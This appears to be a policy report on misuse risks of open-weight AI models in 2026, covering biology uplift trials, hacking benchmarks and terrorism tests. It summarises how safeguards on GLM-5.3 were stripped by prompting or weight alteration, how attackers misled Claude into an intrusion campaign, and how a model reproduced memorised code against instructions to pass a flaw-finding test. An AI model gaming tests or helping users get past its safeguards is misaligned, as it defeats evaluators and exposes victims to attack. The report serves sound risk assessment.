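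In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger study for the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Of 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, they randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual filters for dangerous requests, which made the test closer to the situation of someone using an open-weight model.

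Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no instruction in biology. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

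Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with models also tended to get further before they failed. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

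This uncertainty arises because so few participants completed the core tasks. The researchers had expected 19% to do so without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not have a very large effect, but it does little to show that they had no effect.

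In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. The Active Site estimate is well below fivefold, even at the top of its range.

### The dispute over skill and materials

Many biosecurity researchers expect a lack of tacit knowledge to hold novices back. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or seeing that cells look unhealthy. The Active Site trial gives this view some support, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because watching someone do a task conveys more than reading about it. In an early version of the experiment at Los Alamos, a ChatGPT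 model that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their machines did not have.

Other researchers think the barrier is overstated. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that makes this argument and reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus from synthetic DNA. The Active Site results also partly support this view. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. Participants struggled more with assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Better models could correct these errors of knowledge, and laboratory robots may eventually take over some of the manual work.

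Both laboratory trials studied novices, who have the most to learn. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to gain more, because they can ask precise questions and spot bad answers. An organised group could also pool its members' skills. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents let experts test far more designs. A trial that finds little benefit to novices therefore cannot rule out a larger benefit to trained biologists, although there are far fewer of them.

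The Active Site trial also did not test whether participants could obtain materials or set up a laboratory, since it provided both. Someone acting alone would have to buy equipment and supplies without attracting attention, and a model could help only by giving advice. The completion rates therefore probably overstate a real novice's chances.

The most important physical step to protect may be DNA synthesis, which turns a sequence on a computer into a molecule. Most customers order DNA from commercial companies, which can check both the sequence and the buyer. Chan and colleagues call synthesis a critical control point. Screening works the same way whether the customer got help from a closed model, an open-weight one or a textbook. This supports the view that governments should protect the physical steps first and worry less about which models people can download.

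Screening has gaps, however. It has relied largely on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, and AI design tools can produce different sequences with the same function. Benchtop DNA synthesizers also let some users make DNA instead of ordering it. The agents' scores on *ABC-Bench* suggest that models could help people exploit these gaps, though doing well on a test is much easier than completing an attack. The gaps are reasons to improve screening, but they also mean that a developer publishing a model today cannot count on screening to stop every misuse.

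### Assessments of open-weight models in 2026

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested (versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.5), but less often than the other Chinese models tested.

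The test graded compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a long, confident wrong answer could score as highly as a correct one. The American models had their developers' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had none. This reflects how people would use each model, but it means the gap does not come only from differences in training. CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's refusals and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

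SecureBio ran a broader test called BioTIER, for which 15 specialists wrote 542 questions (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026). A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks, and answer the other 144, which are harmless. The 398 include 149 on research with both good and bad uses, which verified scientists should be able to discuss. Among the 52 models covered in SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious closed model refused almost all of the 398, while the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half. Nearly every model answered almost all the harmless questions, so developers of open-weight models could probably make them more cautious without making them much less useful to scientists.

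Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives a higher refusal rate for a newer open-weight model. Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are averages over different kinds of harm, so they do not show how Beam handles requests about biology.

Better refusals would deter casual users but not someone prepared to remove them, so a model's underlying knowledge matters more. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that its open-weight Code World Model scored no higher than similar open models on biological tests, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add catastrophic risk. Because this comparison measures only added risk, it does not show that the existing models are safe.

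Open-weight models have become more capable since the laboratory trials. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 as equal in general ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, after the Active Site trial had ended. Anyone with suitable hardware can therefore run a model that is probably stronger than those the participants used. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic applies extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight ones. If that holds for biology, open-weight models will soon have similar abilities, or already do, without the safeguards that Anthropic considers necessary. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data could at least partly prevent this, but few developers report doing so thoroughly.

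The laboratory trial also suggests what monitoring could catch. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 each over the trial. A novice who needed that much help from a closed model would leave its developer a long record of suspicious questions, whereas the developer of an open-weight model would not see the questions.

But developers of closed models have to act on such records, and their safeguards have not always worked. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which mostly used closed models, about 90% of the participants with access to models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Some companies have since tightened them. Over three months in 2026, SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30% after Google changed its service, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less often.

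## Cyberattacks

Most of a cyberattack takes place on computers, where an AI agent can do the work itself, whereas a biological attack still requires a laboratory. Researchers can therefore test a model's abilities directly by running the code it writes. In most tests in 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came close to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview, a closed model, only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. There is much less evidence about how criminals have used open-weight models.

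### What the tests measure

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an outsider can misuse. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the change that fixes it. Most tests cover one of three kinds of work.

| Kind of test | What the model starts with | What it has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | A self-contained problem | Solve it, using one or two skills | Combining skills over a long operation |
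| Building an exploit | A program with a known flaw | Make the most powerful exploit it can | Finding the flaw, and getting past other protections |
| Simulated network | Access to one part of a company's network | Complete a long chain of steps | Getting in, and defenders who fight back |

Most of the 2026 evaluations include ExploitBench, a test of the second kind from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model can earn up to 16 points for each flaw. The first points are for reaching the faulty code and making it crash, and the last are for making the program run whatever code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). A model can therefore score fairly well without completing an exploit. Points depend on what the exploit does when the testers' software runs it, not on how the model describes it.

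CyberGym, another common test, measures whether a model can trigger a known flaw when given a description of it. The technical blog post *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the company noze, points out that triggering a known flaw is different from finding a new one.

### UK AISI's measurement of the capability gap

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the fullest public measurement of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. The British institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which it considered candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when each came out. It then looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

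The comparison used 70 short tasks from a larger set of 96 so that it could include older models. Eighteen tasks suit a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, and 19 suit someone with three to ten years. The other eight usually require more than a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

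The long test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading closed models at hacking.

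UK AISI estimated from these results that the gap was four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. V4-Pro was probably more than seven months behind on the network test, because it failed to match even a second-rank closed model that was seven months older.

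The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with 28 cents for V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if success depends partly on luck, but not if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

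AISI gives less weight to the network results because it had only a few simulated networks. When a model stalls, the researchers can't tell whether it lacks a hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real attacks on well-defended companies would be harder. However, the researchers didn't try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, and they think they slightly underestimated what the models can do. Refusals had little effect on the tests. V4-Pro occasionally declined a task but complied after a few repeated requests.

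A shorter delay does not necessarily mean that open-weight models are closer in ability, because the closed models may be improving faster. UK AISI also tracks the length of hacking task, measured by how long it would take a human, that the best models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had changed the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If an open-weight model reaches the closed models' level after a certain delay, the closed models' lead in task length at that moment is

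lead = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

In 2025, open models trailed the best closed models by six to ten months. With a doubling time of eight months, the closed models were ahead by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.4. In 2026, the delay is four to seven months and the doubling time is 4.7 months, so the closed models are ahead by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.8. These rough figures suggest that defenders have less time to prepare, even though the best closed models' lead in capability is at least as large as before.

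UK AISI matched open-weight models only with closed models released before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought an unusually large jump in capability. The institute said it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat that jump, but the answer became clear within weeks.

### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI's test results for GLM-5.2 closely matched UK AISI's. CAISI rated the model as similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. On CTF-Archive, a set of difficult puzzles from a training site for security students, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, Mythos Preview 65.6% and GPT-5.5 70.5%.

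To combine several tests into one rating, CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if its rating were 400 points higher. The method can compare models that did not all take the same tests, although a rating based on few tests is less certain.

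CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how openly the user stated a harmful purpose. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involved building exploits and mentioned no victim. Security professionals also build exploits for legitimate reasons, so a developer can't simply train a model to refuse all such requests.

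Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested K3 before Moonshot published the weights. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models.

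K3 completed the whole network attack, The Last Ones, in one of its ten attempts; the best closed models had completed it in six or seven of ten. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. A year earlier, a version of GPT-OSS that OpenAI had deliberately altered scored zero on similar but simpler attacks unless it received hints.

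Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later, under an MIT licence according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Part of the model's improvement in cybersecurity was deliberate, as Z.ai had trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

Z.ai's own figures show that GLM-5.3 is better at recognising flaws than at exploiting them. Baptista and Chen report that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just above the 83.8% that Z.ai gave for Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. GLM-5.3 thus completed only 25 more tasks in the extra four hours, compared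 with 66 more for Mythos 5, which suggests that the closed model is better at making progress on hard problems.

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far but put it about four months behind the best American models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a technology blogger's account of the assessments, reports that GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on CAISI's version of ExploitBench, while the best American score was 100%. On ExploitGym, a separate test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best American score was 44.4%. Because the top score on ExploitBench is now perfect, the test can no longer be used to measure how far ahead the best closed models are.

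Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into its own index, estimates a longer gap than CAISI does. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. CAISI and Epoch use different tests and statistical methods, so a difference of two or three months between their estimates is not surprising.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

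Anthropic's security researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview by giving each model 410 attempts at the ExploitBench flaws and counting only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. In a second test, on 100 flaws in open-source projects, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the program's behaviour in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero on the second test. The researchers think GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold.

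Complete exploits matter more than partial ones because an attacker usually needs several steps to work together. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), what worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview was that it could combine exploits of individual flaws into an attack that worked from start to finish.

Vonk describes two further experiments. In one, a researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In the other, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. This would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

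GLM-5.3 refuses openly harmful requests, but its safeguards were easy to bypass. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports success rates in simulated tests ranging from 64%, for misleading the model through ordinary prompts, to 100%, for altering its weights. Altering the weights cost Anthropic about $4,400, and its researchers estimate that an experienced team would pay about $1,200. The altered model refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Other people published altered versions within days of the model's release.

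The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. However, Vonk notes that only the prompting method can be used on Claude. The other two need access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. Restricting this access is a security advantage of a closed model, but the methods' failure does not show that Claude's training to refuse is harder to undo.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai. It sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheaper alternative, so Anthropic benefits if customers and governments consider open-weight models dangerous. OpenAI, another competitor, also warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills after Z.ai's announcement. These interests are a reason to seek independent confirmation, which other evaluators have provided for much of what Anthropic found about the model's abilities. The conclusion that GLM-5.3 significantly increases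 what malicious people can do rests more on judgement. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the same abilities.

GLM-5.3 changed the baseline for marginal risk. GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6, which anyone could already pay to use with Anthropic's safeguards in place. GLM-5.3 came close to matching a model that Anthropic had never offered to the general public. Downloading it therefore gave people more than a cheaper substitute for a commercial product. They still needed data-centre hardware to run the full model, but could rent it.

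### Why one model gets different scores

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. It refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to show similar abilities in December 2025, with GPT-5.2.

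Irregular also studied how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory. Comparing that code with the altered version can reveal the planted flaw. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when the researchers forbade it. Closed models also use their memory this way. Tests on well-known code may therefore overstate how well any of these models would do on a company's private software.

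On 2 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported, based on a test of GLM-5.2, that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then tested GLM-5.3, which averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed how its software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 with the new settings, and Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reported these results in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

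With the corrected settings, GLM-5.3 reached the highest of the test's five levels on eight flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. Running all 41 tasks took about 74 hours and would have cost around $680. An evaluator who stopped after the first run would have concluded that GLM-5.3 was nearly harmless.

At least five different figures describe GLM-5.3's performance on ExploitBench:

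| Evaluator | Result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, first run | 3.8% | Points, from one attempt per flaw |
| Anthropic | 12.2% | Complete exploits, as a share of 410 attempts |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, corrected run | 52.1% | Points, from one attempt per flaw |
| Z.ai | 54.4% | Points |
| CAISI | 61.1% | Points, from the best of three attempts per flaw |

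These figures are mostly compatible. Anthropic's is much lower because it gives no credit for partial success, and CAISI's is higher partly because it allows three attempts. CAISI's 61.1% for GLM-5.3 and its July figure of 57.2% for Mythos Preview don't show that GLM-5.3 had overtaken Mythos Preview unless CAISI counted attempts the same way both times. Anthropic tested the two models side by side and found Mythos Preview slightly ahead. GLM-5.2 also has two different scores from CAISI, 21.4% in its own report and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3.

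CAISI and Anthropic switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards when they measured ability, so the scores show what those models could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards, not for an ordinary customer. The gap between what these two users can get is much smaller for open-weight models.

All the ExploitBench results are for V8 running on its own. A real browser has further layers of protection, so controlling V8 alone does not give an attacker control of the computer. The flaws are also public, so the models may have seen explanations of them during training. But the Japanese institute also warns against relying too heavily on low scores, since an attacker can give an open-weight model better tools and information than the evaluators did.

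### The South Korean attacks and the misuse of closed models

In late September and early October 2026, attackers targeted financial institutions in South Korea, reportedly using a DeepSeek model. The evidence that they used the model is weaker than the evidence for the attacks themselves. Even if they used it, that would not show that the attacks depended on open weights, because DeepSeek and other companies also offer its models through online services. An attacker using a monitored service would have been in much the same position as a customer of a closed model.

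Open weights would have mattered more if the attackers ran a private copy, removed its refusals, or chose a host that did not monitor its customers. The model's role also matters, because helping to word a few emails would have contributed much less than carrying out the intrusion. Without those details, the case provides little evidence about whether keeping DeepSeek's weights private would have prevented anything.

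Low price and the chance to use it without supervision are plausible reasons for choosing a DeepSeek model. Superior ability is unlikely to be the reason, at least if the model was V4-Pro or something similar, because UK AISI found that V4-Pro lagged behind closed models that had been on sale for months.

Criminals and spies have also used closed models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. In November 2025 it described a spying campaign that used Claude Code against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had persuaded Claude that the work was legitimate security testing. Keeping the weights private did not prevent either campaign, but it let Anthropic detect them, close the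 accounts and warn victims.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that privately run open-weight models could spread this way of working much further. One person could direct several agents through different stages of an intrusion without a company monitoring them. Saxe thinks no single task holds back most cybercrime, so an agent that helps with many stages could change it more than one that excels at finding software flaws. This is a prediction, but the two Claude campaigns show that directing agents through an intrusion already works to some extent.

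Evidence of serious harm from the newest open-weight models is still scarce. Nathan Lambert, who tracks open-weight models, wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. Researchers told Axios in June that they worried about criminal use of GLM-5.2, but *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) notes that many AI-made exploits seen in real attacks were still poor.

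Lambert's observation is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence that GLM-5.3 is harmless, because five or six weeks is a short time and attacks using a privately run model are hard to attribute. The Japanese institute mentions a reported case in which attackers installed an open-weight model on a cloud account they had taken over, so at least some attackers run these models themselves.

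### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects, including operating systems and browsers. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 of them were of medium to high severity and that some were about 40 years old. Z.ai also keeps a public ledger of the flaws, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

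Defenders have found even more vulnerabilities with closed models. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues describe this early access as a head start before attackers had similar models. The head start lasted less than five months, from April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August.

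Defenders outside such a programme can still use an open-weight model. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in on its systems, it used GLM-5.2 because American models had refused its requests, Axios reports. Investigating an attack means handling malicious code, which can trigger safeguards meant to stop people from preparing one. Small companies and volunteer programmers may also find an open-weight model good enough. The security company Semgrep tested models on a common website flaw, in which a site fails to check whether a user may see a particular record. GLM-5.2 scored about 39%, against 32% to 37% for Claude Code, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. The score combines the share of real flaws found with the share of reports that were correct, so all these tools missed many flaws or raised many false alarms.

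False alarms create work for the people who maintain software. noze reports that in the research behind CyberGym, models produced 759 crashes that might have indicated new flaws, and manual checking confirmed nine, or about one for every 84 crashes. Better models should improve this ratio, but a volunteer who receives hundreds of reports still has to check them, write patches and make sure the patches don't break anything, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works.

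Publishing a patch also reveals where the flaw was. Attackers can study the change and build an exploit that works against anyone who hasn't installed it. ExploitBench closely resembles this situation because CAISI gives the model both the flawed program and the patch. GLM-5.3's gains on the test are therefore most relevant to the period between a patch's release and its installation. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to be the main danger in the months after Mythos Preview appeared.

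The faster attackers can exploit a known flaw, the more computers are still unpatched when they do. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a million computers have a flaw and half of those still vulnerable install the patch every two weeks. If attackers need four weeks to build an exploit, 250,000 computers are still vulnerable when they finish. If a model lets them build it in one day, about 950,000 are. To reduce that number to 250,000, half the remaining computers would have to install the patch every 12 hours, 28 times as fast as before. Phones and browsers that update themselves might come close to that rate. Hospital equipment and factory controls often can't, because their operators have to test each change or stop work to install it.

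The Japanese institute suggests using evaluations of open-weight models to decide which flaws to patch first. If a model exploits a flaw in an evaluation, a company that uses the affected software might patch that flaw sooner. Existing lists rank flaws by severity and by whether attackers are using them, but not by whether a freely available model can exploit them. 日本時事新聞 notes that the institute has not yet tested whether its method improves decisions.

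Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of automated searches for flaws to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Large companies and others in programmes like Glasswing still have better access. But this advantage now lasts only months, some organisations take longer than that to patch their systems, and the defenders with the fewest staff are often the least likely to get early access. Kapoor and colleagues also made an assumption about the balance between attack and defence. The tests cannot settle it because they measure what models can do for an attacker, but not how quickly everyone else can respond.

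A Lawfare article concludes that governments should put more effort into strengthening computer systems and less into restricting models, because it considers keeping dangerous models from criminals an unwinnable battle. Better security does help against every attacker, whatever model the attacker uses. But strengthening systems takes time, and delaying attackers' access to a new ability gives defenders more of it. If the gap stays at four to seven months, the delay most helps organisations that can find and install patches within that period. Even a year might not be enough for the slowest organisations.

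## Terrorism, propaganda and sexual abuse material

Open weights matter most clearly in the production of sexual abuse images, because many offenders prefer tools they can run privately. The best-documented terrorist cases involve ChatGPT, a closed service. Propagandists and fraudsters have used both open and closed models.

| Misuse | On record | Inferred | Do open weights matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
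| Terrorism | Attackers have consulted hosted chatbots | Models without refusals would help more attackers | They remove refusals and monitoring, but known cases are rare |
| Propaganda and fraud | Campaigns have used open-weight and closed models | Cheaper text deceives more people | They make campaigns harder to detect and stop |
| Sexual abuse images | Monitors find thousands of AI-made images a year | Much more circulates in private | Yes, but mainly the weights of image and video models |

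### Testing models with terrorists' questions

Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July 2026. It put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Other people had altered two of the open-weight models to remove their refusals. The group made each request once, in English, and did not try to trick the models. Some requests stated a wish to cause harm, some gave no purpose, and some claimed to come from a researcher. To judge whether an answer helped, the group compared it with what a competent person could find on the web in a similar time.

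Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) found that about a third of the models' answers gave usable help beyond a web search. The models fully refused 57% of the requests, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content anyway. Changing only the stated purpose, from causing harm to doing research, raised the compliance rate from 17% to 42%. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. Developers seem to have aimed safety training mainly at the dangers they thought of first.

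Claude, Anthropic's closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. The two altered models and two from Mistral ranked lowest. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that openness did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. That is fair for the models as their developers released them, although four closed models are a small sample. It does not hold once people alter the weights. The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, these two could account for up to seven percentage points of the overall one-third compliance rate.

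The group repeated the exercise in October with more than 130 models, and three in five failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* gives the rule: a model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100, or if it gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This is a demanding standard. Suppose a test has 200 such questions and a model slips on 1% of them at random. Its chance of failing is

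1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%. A strict rule makes sense if one good answer is enough to do harm, but it puts a model that slips once in the same category as one that answers everything.

The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights scored 97 on a terrorism safety test as released and about 3 after someone had removed its refusals. Every altered model failed. Tech Against Terrorism also counted more than 29,000 pages on Hugging Face that advertised uncensored or unprotected models, though many of these models are probably compressed copies of the same few. Hugging Face replied that it removes content that breaks its rules, and that some of the group's recommendations could undermine open research. Meta pointed to its safety tests and its ban on harmful uses, neither of which affects a copy that someone has altered.

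A Llama model small enough for a laptop will answer almost any question, but it has much less knowledge than the leading models. The benchmark also covers only the models' answers. Nobody tried to act on the advice, and the biology trials found that people with good information can still fail at the practical work. The October report found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot.

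Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued earlier in 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient but does not transform what they can do. Terrorists have usually chosen cheap, simple and adaptable tools, and many of the predicted AI threats remain hypothetical. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion, because an altered model on a private computer is also cheap, simple and adaptable. His description fits small models better than large ones, which need expensive hardware. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much help a small model provides beyond what a search engine does, which the benchmark's overall average does not show.

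### Recorded attacks and the bias in counting them

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of more than 30 public cases in which AI helped someone prepare terrorism or other mass violence. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. A death counts as linked if the attacker used AI to prepare, whether or not the attack would have happened without it.

The cases with the most public detail involve ChatGPT. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a cell aligned with Al Qaeda used it to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. Finnish court records describe a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT to research a stabbing, according to SOFX's *Eight of ten AI chatbots assisted teen users planning violent attacks*. In another case, a shooter allegedly planned an attack with ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not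 contact the local police although its own safety team had recommended it. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* uses that case to argue for better safeguards. The case also shows that monitoring helps only if someone acts on the warning.

Hosted chatbots often help users plan violence even when no one has modified them to stop refusing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had testers pose as teenagers planning violence. Perplexity assisted in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude refused in 68% of its responses. An attacker who can get an answer from a free app has little need for a private model, unless they worry about leaving a record.

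The lack of comparable cases with open-weight models is weak evidence that they are rare. What reaches the public depends on detection:

recorded cases = actual cases × share that someone detects

Suppose 100 people misused a closed service and 100 misused private copies of an open-weight model. If investigators detected 30% of the first group and 3% of the second, they would record 30 cases involving the closed service and three involving the open-weight model, even though both kinds of misuse were equally common.

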